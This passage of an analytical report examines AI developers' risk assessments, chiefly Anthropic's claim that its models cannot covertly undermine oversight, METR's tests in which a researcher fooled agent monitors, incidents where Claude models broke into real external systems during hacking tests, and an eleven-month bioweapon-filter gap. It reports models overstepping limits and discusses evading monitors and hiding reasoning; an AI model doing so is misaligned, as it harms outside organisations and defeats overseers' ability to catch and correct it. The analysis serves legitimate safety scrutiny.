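The remaining claim, Claim 1, is that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. It comes first in the argument because many of the other claims depend on it. If a model lacks this ability, a developer who has looked carefully for misaligned behaviour and found none has good evidence that there is little of it.

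Suppose that before looking at any records, an assessor gives pervasive misalignment a 10 percent chance. An aligned model would leave a clean record. A misaligned one that couldn't hide would have only a 10 percent chance of leaving a clean record. After seeing one, the assessor's belief in misalignment falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1 percent

A misaligned model that is good at hiding might still leave a clean record 80 percent of the time. A clean record would then lower the assessor's estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned only from 10 to about 8 percent.

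The other factors would change at the same time. Controls that depend on detection would stop less, and rare misbehaviour would be harder to rule out. With further invented figures, the calculation for a model that can hide becomes:

| Kind | Exists | Harm | Not stopped | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 8% | 20% | 90% | 1.44% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 1% | 60% | 0.06% |

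The total rises nearly 14-fold, from about 0.115 to 1.56 percent. An assessor who raised one factor at a time would badly underestimate the effect. In this example, the chance that Claim 1 is false therefore matters more than any other single input.

A clean record can't establish Claim 1, because a model that hides misbehaviour well would produce the same record. The developer has to test the model's ability to hide directly, for instance by telling it to evade its monitors. OpenAI's Astra, as described earlier, could underperform without detection when researchers asked it to. That result concerns a different company's model and only one form of hiding, but it gives some reason to doubt the general premise that models can't hide misbehaviour.

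A person can also play the part of the model to test a developer's safeguards. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors that check the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors.

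That conclusion depends on models usually having to work out complicated plans in writing, where a monitor can read them. The monitors themselves weren't a strong barrier to someone who could plan in private. METR's finding supports Claim 1 as long as models need written reasoning for difficult plans and that reasoning accurately reflects what they are doing.

Training can damage that honesty. If a developer scores a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, training may favour reasoning that looks acceptable to the grader, whatever the model then does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, has a section on Anthropic having exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot". Other sections cover training on examples of misaligned behaviour and a case in which agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. That case bears on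 Claim 5 rather than Claim 1, because a monitor can't catch even a clumsy attempt in a place it doesn't cover.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Business Standard reports that, according to Anthropic, models may also understand their oversight better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it.

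### Misbehaviour in plain view

Even if Claim 1 is true, Anthropic could still miss misbehaviour, because someone also has to look for it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems.

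Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident. The first search had missed a group of records, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. One record showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access in January. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and each was connected to the internet although it was supposed to be a simulation.

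The models in these incidents did not hide their reasoning. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. All of this was readable in its reasoning. The incidents are therefore little evidence that models can misbehave covertly, and are arguably slight evidence that they don't usually try to.

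The incidents do weaken the inference that no misaligned behaviour occurred because none was observed. According to the letter, the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months, and nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and announced the incidents a week later, so it could find most of them quickly once it looked. But nobody had searched those records for this kind of event before July, so an absence of reports from the first half of 2026 would have been almost worthless as evidence that such incidents weren't happening.

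Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million records, which included many other tests and training environments. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The result is reassuring about the kind of incident that Anthropic was looking for. The search also found all four known cases, but this is a small test, and the result is compatible with a search that finds only 47 percent of such cases. The method provides little evidence about harm that needs no internet connection. For example, a model that subtly weakened a piece of safety research would leave no web address for the first scan to find.

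Using Claude to review the records raises the question in Claim 1 again, because the reviewer's verdict would be less reliable if models were inclined to cover for one another. Nothing in these four cases suggests that this happened, and Anthropic has little choice, since people couldn't read 9.2 million records. Anthropic can check the reviewer by having people read a random sample of the records Claude cleared, or by secretly adding records of known misbehaviour to see whether Claude flags them.

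### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has assessed this risk, which it used to call sabotage, several times since 2025. Its conclusions were:

| Date | Assessment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | First full Risk Report | Very low |
| April 2026 | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
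| June 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, after a correction |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report, on Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They assessed the situation in early summer 2025, largely on evidence gathered up to 20 August, and published in late October. They also meant the conclusion to apply to future models that met certain conditions, so that Anthropic wouldn't have to start again with every release. The pilot was practice for obligations that Anthropic expected to have later under its own safety policy.

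Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with the company's prior expectations, based on its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers had found it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. It then turns to the alignment assessment. By August, the argument began with the claim about covert capabilities and used the evidence from earlier models and from deliberately training misaligned models to support Claim 3. The new order is better because a reader who doubts the first claim can immediately see which later claims to doubt as well.

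In its April update, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", the same rating as in October, but judged it higher than for earlier models. It warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigation to keep risks low, though it saw an achievable path to significant improvement, at least for the failures it had identified. The increase was too small to change the category, so the rating alone did not show it.

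The difference between neighbouring ratings can be small in practice. The executive summary of the June document originally described alignment risk as "low", while a later section described it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, but less than two months later the official rating was "low".

Anthropic changed its rating in August more because of uncertainty than because of new proof of danger. It explained that disclosures of recent hacking incidents had made it less sure of its judgement, and noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The disclosures came after 15 July, the assessment's reference date. Anthropic had rated the same model, Mythos 5, "very low" in June, so for that model only the company's knowledge had changed.

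Raising a rating for this reason is sound. In the invented example, the risk is 0.115 percent if models can't hide their misbehaviour and 1.56 percent if they can. An assessor who puts the chance that they can at 5 percent should estimate a total risk of

0.95 × 0.115 + 0.05 × 1.56 ≈ 0.19 percent

If an unexpected incident raises that chance to 20 percent, the estimate more than doubles, to about 0.40 percent, even though nobody has seen a model hide anything. Doubt raises the estimate because any error is much more likely to understate the risk than overstate it.

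By the same logic, the rating could come down again without any change to the models if better tests of covert ability gave reassuring results. It could also go up much further. Anthropic would have to decide beforehand which results would change the rating, because a company that raises its rating out of general unease has no clear criterion for lowering it.

Anthropic published its assessment together with a review of it by Claude. The review can be useful where it points out a gap in the reasoning, because readers can check the criticism without trusting Claude. Claude's agreement would be much weaker evidence, because the assessment is about whether Claude models might be misaligned and good at hiding it, and such a model would also write a favourable review.

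### What METR could check

Outside reviewers can test whether a developer's argument is coherent, but how well they can assess the facts depends on what the developer shows them. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face agents, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot, and its access has varied considerably between reviews.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. Anthropic removes text from the public versions if it could help people misuse a model or would reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justifies. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) also asked METR and its internal Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. This check matters because readers of the public version can't tell whether a redaction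 hides a weakness in the argument.

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 because the report had changed. One covers the version Anthropic released on 11 February. The other covers a revised version METR received on 3 March, which it expected to be similar in content to the updated public version. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finds that the report generally represents its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in some places. METR undertook to publish a further review if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinion, which helps prevent a developer from quoting a favourable review of an outdated version.

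Between these reviews of single reports, METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concentrates on *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without their developer's authorisation or control. This corresponds most closely to the escape pathways on Anthropic's list. The METR researcher's weeks of testing Anthropic's monitors were part of this work.

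That exercise is better evidence than a review of documents, because METR could discover something that Anthropic hadn't written down. But its use is limited because the assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos 5 or described Model 2. "Very hard for current models" is a finding about ability, so an assessor who relied on it in August would need to know that the newer models hadn't become much better at planning without leaving a trace. METR adds that none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

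The review of the August assessment was less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could test whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but could not independently check that evidence, for example by drawing their own sample of records or attacking the monitors again.

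Anthropic could redact any part of that review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the published text is what the reviewers thought. However, if a developer can block unfavourable reviews, the public sees only the reviews the developer allowed, so a series of favourable ones is weaker evidence than it seems.

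METR agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and it expected different terms for later work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers another part of the August report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people couldn't manage it. For this review, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

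With that access, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. METR also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious harm. But a company that doesn't notice its models have crossed the threshold loses some of the warning time it was meant to provide.

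## What happens to a rating when a control was not running?

A small share of use without controls can contribute most of the remaining risk, as the ransomware example showed. The developer can include that share in its estimate only if it knows about it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had unknowingly left one route to its models without its filters against biological weapons for eleven months.

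### Eleven months without the classifiers

The filters are blocking classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with them in May 2025. From then until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

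The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that it also switched off the logging of the classifiers' alerts, so reviewers had no record of the alerts that requests should have set off. Anthropic still had the conversations and could search them later.

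In May 2025 Anthropic said that it manually vetted people who used its models without these classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level attacker. Anthropic accepts that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for instance as a red-teamer.

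### What the look-back review found

Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had written on the platforms during the gap and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts:

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
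| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

How far this result rules out misuse depends mostly on the share of harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 would catch. The Next Web gives no figure for it, although its account of the review is otherwise detailed. Suppose the model catches each harmful conversation independently with the same probability, and staff recognise every one it catches. The table shows the largest number of harmful conversations that would still have at least a 5 percent chance of all escaping:

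| Share that the screening catches | Harmful conversations that could all escape |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If the screening model is good, the review comes close to ruling out misuse by the ordinary contractors, but a poor model could leave dozens of harmful conversations among the millions that nobody read. Even a screening model that usually works well might miss all of the harmful conversations if one careful person wrote them in the same disguised style.

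Anthropic's experience with another monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by AI agents inside the company, is a reason for caution. A second stage of that monitor removes false alarms before people read what is left. Mowshowitz notes that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. The look-back had to make an even larger reduction, from 133 million exchanges to a number that staff could handle. It used a different method, so it may not have discarded real problems in the same way, but someone would have to measure how many it missed.

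Anthropic could use the red-teaming on the platforms to estimate what share of harmful conversations Sonnet 5 catches. It could list the conversations in which it had asked contractors to request harmful biological content, and count how many Sonnet 5 flagged. If there were 500 (an invented figure) and Sonnet 5 flagged 378, it caught about 76 percent. It would probably catch a smaller share of a real attacker's conversations, because red-teamers have no reason to hide their purpose from the company paying them.

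Setting the red-teaming transcripts aside could also exclude real misuse. A red-teaming job would have been good cover for an attacker, since people expect red-teamers to ask about weapons. Finding nothing of concern in 30 random transcripts out of 378 is only moderately reassuring, because if 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would still have had about a 5 percent chance of missing all of them.

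Staff also had to judge intent from the text. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that a separate search of 30 days of use, which Anthropic described in September 2026, found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity. Anthropic couldn't be certain whether the people behind them meant harm or were doing legitimate science. "No clearly concerning misuse" may therefore describe conversations that a reviewer couldn't classify as well as harmless ones.

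Part of Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on the screening. Most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic believes sustained help from a model raises the risk more than a single exchange does. Mowshowitz agrees this is likely but thinks one exchange could still help a lot, because an attacker may be stuck on one step. An attacker could also have spread a project over many short conversations, since the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. To check for this, Anthropic would have to group the transcripts by person before screening them.

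### How much risk had Anthropic run?

A driver who goes eleven months without a seat belt and never crashes is uninjured, but he has still taken the risk of driving unbelted. Similarly, the look-back provides evidence about harm while the classifiers were off, but to estimate the risk, an assessor has to ask what could have happened during that time.

Suppose that five of the 200 ransomware criminals had taken contractor jobs on a platform with no controls, and that each made one attempt. With the original uplift of 0.04, the model would have added 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 successes on average. The developer would have estimated 0.01, because it believed that its blocking and detection were running. The risk through this route was 20 times the developer's estimate, but there was still an 82 percent chance (0.96⁵) that the model would add no successful attack, so a clean result afterwards would be little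 evidence that the gap was minor.

The risk in Anthropic's case depends on what the missing classifiers would have prevented. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards on its 2025 models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Those models were too weak to help an expert much, which limits the risk for the early months. But Anthropic gives no such assurance about its newer models, and Clubic reports that Anthropic used the feedback platforms to rate answers from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If contractors had early versions of those models before April 2026, the last weeks of the gap may have been more dangerous than all the earlier weeks combined.

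Even a low probability also matters when the potential harm is severe. Anthropic estimates that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars or more in expected damage. A chance a thousand times smaller would still mean hundreds of millions.

### Correcting the February rating

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel (already existing) chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By then, the classifiers had been off on the feedback platforms for about nine months. The February report listed manual vetting of exempt users among the protections, and Anthropic now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk to "low".

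The February weapons rating relied on a false assumption about where the controls were running. An assessor who had known the facts then would have needed a different rating. By contrast, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating mainly because it had become less certain.

Correcting the old rating also lets readers compare it with later ones. Clubic gives the August rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible". Someone comparing that with the uncorrected February rating would conclude that the risk had risen in six months, and might look for the cause in the newer models. After the correction, both ratings are "low", and readers can see that the risk in February was higher than first rated. But the ratings have no published numerical ranges, so readers can't tell whether the gap doubled the estimated risk or multiplied it by 20.

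Closing the gap in April did not bring the rating back to "very low". That seems reasonable, since the models had become more capable in the meantime and finding the gap was evidence that other controls might not be running either.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for readers interested in security, calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The complaint has some force, because the change appears deep inside a 186-page document and most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. Still, Anthropic published both the error and its consequence. It would be better practice to mark the correction on the February report as well, where people who rely on the old rating would see it.

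Outside review had little chance of catching the mistake. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, not its sections on weapons. A reviewer of the weapons sections would have read about classifiers, bug bounties and vetting, and to catch the mistake would have needed to ask about a route the report left out.

### Testing a control and checking that it runs

The February report describes Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which included red teaming and a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Such tests measure how often people can get a harmful request past a running filter. The contractors didn't need a jailbreak, because no working filter checked their requests. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them entirely rather than found a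 jailbreak.

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to verify both that a control is in place and that it is effective. For a filter on an AI service, verifying that it is in place means showing that every request passes through it, whatever route the request takes to the model. A developer can do this in several ways without skilled attackers.

One way to check that the filter is running is to send a harmless test phrase that it is set to block through each route every day. If the phrase gets an answer, the filter isn't running on that route. This would have revealed the gap on the first day if someone had included the feedback platforms in the list of routes. Testing only a sample of routes finds gaps more slowly. If a developer tests one of 20 routes at random each day, there is a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) that a particular route will still be untested after 30 days.

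Another check, which doesn't need a complete list, is to count the requests that the model answers and, separately, the requests that the filter examines. The two totals should match, apart from approved exemptions. The gap involved about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, so the difference would have been hard to overlook. But the counts have to come from independent systems. The flag disabled both the blocking and the record of alerts, so an investigator who looked only at the classifier's records would have seen no sign of trouble.

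The lack of alerts was a sign that the classifier might not be running. Red-teamers on the platforms were asking for harmful content, and Sonnet 5 later flagged 378 of their transcripts. A working classifier should have raised alerts on many of the same conversations. Staff might have assumed that red-teaming was exempt, but then they should have known who had approved the exemption and which other traffic it covered.

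### Other gaps that nobody has found

Because of its discovery, Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of use before anyone notices.

A second failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which had no blocking biological classifiers running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the contractors' access had lasted several weeks and had included Mythos Preview for about two of them. An assessor who used 90 minutes as the length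 of exposure would underestimate it by a factor of more than 200. Anthropic reviewed the logs, judged the risk low, and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

The August report describes other controls that had stopped working, or had never applied, without anyone noticing. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't monitor started a group of agents that ran without permission checks on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

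These cases came to light through a tip, an investigation into a model's odd behaviour and an accident. None of these is a routine check that controls are running, so it would be unwise to assume that Anthropic has found most of the gaps. In a follow-up letter about the hacking tests that had reached real systems, Representative Casar's office similarly asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Staff had already missed a fourth incident in their first search.

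Anthropic has since closed the classifier gap and the route to the API key. It also says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published after the July hacking incidents, that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, the kind of mistake that let the agents run without permission checks. These controls may not help on a contractor platform, where the people affected are outside the company and often aren't using agents.

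Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps in their own systems. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other developers have checked.

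## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

When Anthropic raised its February weapons risk rating from "very low" to "low", it corrected an estimate. Whether a low risk was acceptable is a separate question, which depends on what people gain from the model, who would suffer if something went wrong, and how much danger they are willing to accept. Biologists and security engineers have no special authority on those matters.

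Ziosi and colleagues separate assessing a risk from deciding whether to accept it, and place them in different stages of risk management. In *risk analysis*, assessors work out how likely and how severe the harm is. In *risk evaluation*, decision-makers compare the result with criteria they set during planning, then accept the risk or ask for more mitigation.

Suppose the estimate in the ransomware example is $1.1 million a year and the limit is $1 million. A manager who is responsible for both the estimate and the release could lower the estimate to $0.99 million by assuming 180 attackers instead of 200, and outsiders would probably never notice. If someone else decides on the release, the manager has less reason to adjust the estimate. The decision-maker then has to ask for better controls or openly accept a risk above the limit.

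### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

A *fixed limit* is the highest probability that a company will accept for harm of a given severity. The limit is usually lower for worse harms. For example, the developer might accept at most a 25 percent chance a year of an extra ransomware attack, and at most a 1 percent chance of one that costs over $100 million. With blocking and detection in place, the chance of an extra attack is 33 percent, which is over the limit, and the chance of one that costs over $100 million is about 0.4 percent, which is within it. A fixed limit makes it easy to compare assessments over time. But someone has to justify the number, and a company just below it has no reason to reduce the risk further.

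British safety law often requires companies to reduce risk *as far as reasonably practicable*. A company has to keep adding controls until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a better monitor costs $100,000 a year and cuts the expected loss from $0.8 million to $0.4 million. The company should buy it, even if $0.8 million is already under its limit. It wouldn't have to spend another $5 million a year on identity checks that save only $40,000 more. On its own, this criterion could allow a very large risk that no one can reduce cheaply, so it works best with an upper limit.

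A *balance against benefits* compares the remaining harm with the good the product does. If the same model helps security staff prevent two ransomware attacks a year, it saves $4 million, five times the expected loss. But the seller often estimates the benefits, and the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk. A bank with a large security team may be safer overall, while a small clinic without one may only be more exposed. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer use this argument only when no further control is practicable.

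In a *comparison with available systems*, the developer counts only the marginal risk. If eight of the ten attackers who get usable help could have got the same help from a rival's model, the developer counts only the other two. The expected loss falls from $800,000 to $160,000 a year.

The ransomware risk is therefore unacceptable under the fixed limit and, until the developer buys the monitor, under the practicability test. It is acceptable under the other two criteria. A company that chose its criterion after seeing the estimate could probably find one that allowed the release.

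### Why the limit needs a margin

A *safety margin* is the gap between the limit and the highest estimate that a company will accept. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the true loss is more than three times the central estimate. To keep the chance of exceeding the $1 million limit at or below 5 percent, the company can accept only estimates up to about $333,000. If better evidence reduces that factor from three to 1.5, the company can accept estimates up to about $667,000. A developer can therefore meet the criterion by lowering the risk or by learning more about it. The ransomware estimate of $800,000 would be too high with either factor.

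Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Risk can also grow between assessments. If criminals learn to use the model better and the uplift it gives them grows by 5 percent a month, the expected loss will be 34 percent higher after six months. Even if the estimate is exact, the expected loss would have to start below about $746,000 to stay under the limit until the next assessment.

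Adding one margin at the end is better than adding caution at every step. If an assessor sets each of four inputs 1.5 times too high as a precaution, their product is about five times too high, and a reader who sees only the product can't tell how much of it is caution.

### How three developers decide

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic might have had to pause development under this policy even if its competitors carried on.

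Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in February 2026, relies more on the company explaining its decisions in Risk Reports, which give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this lets Anthropic warn that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

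If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust is an independent group that can elect a majority of the board, and it kept this power when Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to Exame. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The policy separately requires an outside review if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

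OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie the decision more closely to the capability thresholds described earlier. The comparison below uses the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company; the board and the Trust must also approve the report if marginal risk played a part | Company leaders, on the advice of a staff Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can overrule them | An internal governance body |
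| On what evidence | A Risk Report, in some cases with an outside review | Reports on the model's capabilities and its safeguards | A safety case for each critical capability the model has reached |
| If the criterion is not met | Anthropic can proceed if it publishes its reasons | Adequate safeguards have to come first, before release at the "High" level and also during development at "Critical" | No general release until the governance body finds the safety case adequate |

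In all three companies, the people who accept the risk belong to the organisation that wants to sell the model, although Anthropic's Trust gives outsiders some influence. The Trust's approval will carry more weight if it sometimes refuses. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors. This could help directors resist pressure to release a model too soon, though investors may see it as a disadvantage.

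People also disagree about whether Anthropic had the right to change its rule. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. A company sometimes has good reason to revise a criterion, since early ones may be badly designed. But a criterion offers little protection if the company can drop it when it would require a pause.

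Smaller changes also make assessments harder to compare. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing it with the February report has to check whether the model, the evidence or the threshold has changed.

### How the written frameworks scored

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of which came from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

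They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but copying has the lowest ceiling in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance, because there are fewer good examples of how to set a limit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

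A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of controls. In the ransomware example, a developer that settles for 90 percent blocking and 50 percent detection has accepted an expected loss of $0.8 million a year, even if nobody has calculated it. Outsiders can't check whether the controls keep residual risk below a tolerance that the company hasn't stated. Stating the tolerance in writing also makes later increases obvious.

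The team found little independent oversight of these decisions. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments had also weakened without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company lists its changes and the reasons for them.

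The scores measure how closely each document matches a particular ideal, which the researchers took from the framework by Campos and colleagues. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, and some of them also co-wrote that framework. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that scored 34 percent. The finding on risk tolerance is still convincing because it depends less on these choices than the overall ranking does, and readers can check for themselves whether a framework contains a number.

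### When a rival's model could do the same harm

One argument for comparing a model with its competitors is that if criminals can get equally good help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents few attacks and deprives honest customers of something useful. Some people add that a developer at the front can do more for safety than one that has fallen behind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who objects to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

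The objection to this argument is that every developer can make it. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models without controls, and the 200 ransomware criminals can switch between them freely. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals use the other two, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero. But together the three models add 8 successful attacks and $16 million of losses a year. A fourth company could justify entering the market in the same way.

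Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry. A developer that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed may also be wrong, because its own decision can influence theirs. Holding a model back may make it easier for a rival to do the same, while a rival may cite the model's release to justify its own.

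The comparison is most persuasive when the alternative can't be withdrawn. If thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk. The comparison is weaker when the alternative is a commercial service whose owner could tighten its filters at any time.

Two models with the same hacking scores may also have very different safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, described earlier, some leading models were far easier to break than others. A developer that relies on a comparison with a rival's product should therefore run the same tests on that product with its controls switched on.

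A reasonable compromise would be to publish both residual and marginal risk, and to set a limit on residual risk that no comparison with other developers can override. Anthropic's requirement for approval by the board and the Trust is useful because it makes the company acknowledge when it relies on marginal risk. But the directors and trustees face the same competitors as the managers, and may find the same argument persuasive. A limit that applied to every developer would address this more directly, because no company could then justify exceeding it by pointing to the others.

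### May a company accept risk on the public's behalf?

A patient who agrees to an implant takes a risk for her own benefit, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used the model. The company's owners would also bear only part of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in total damage, and that the company is worth $1.5 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion, while society's is $100 billion. If the release would earn shareholders $20 billion, it is a good bet for them but a bad one for society unless other people gain at least $80 billion.

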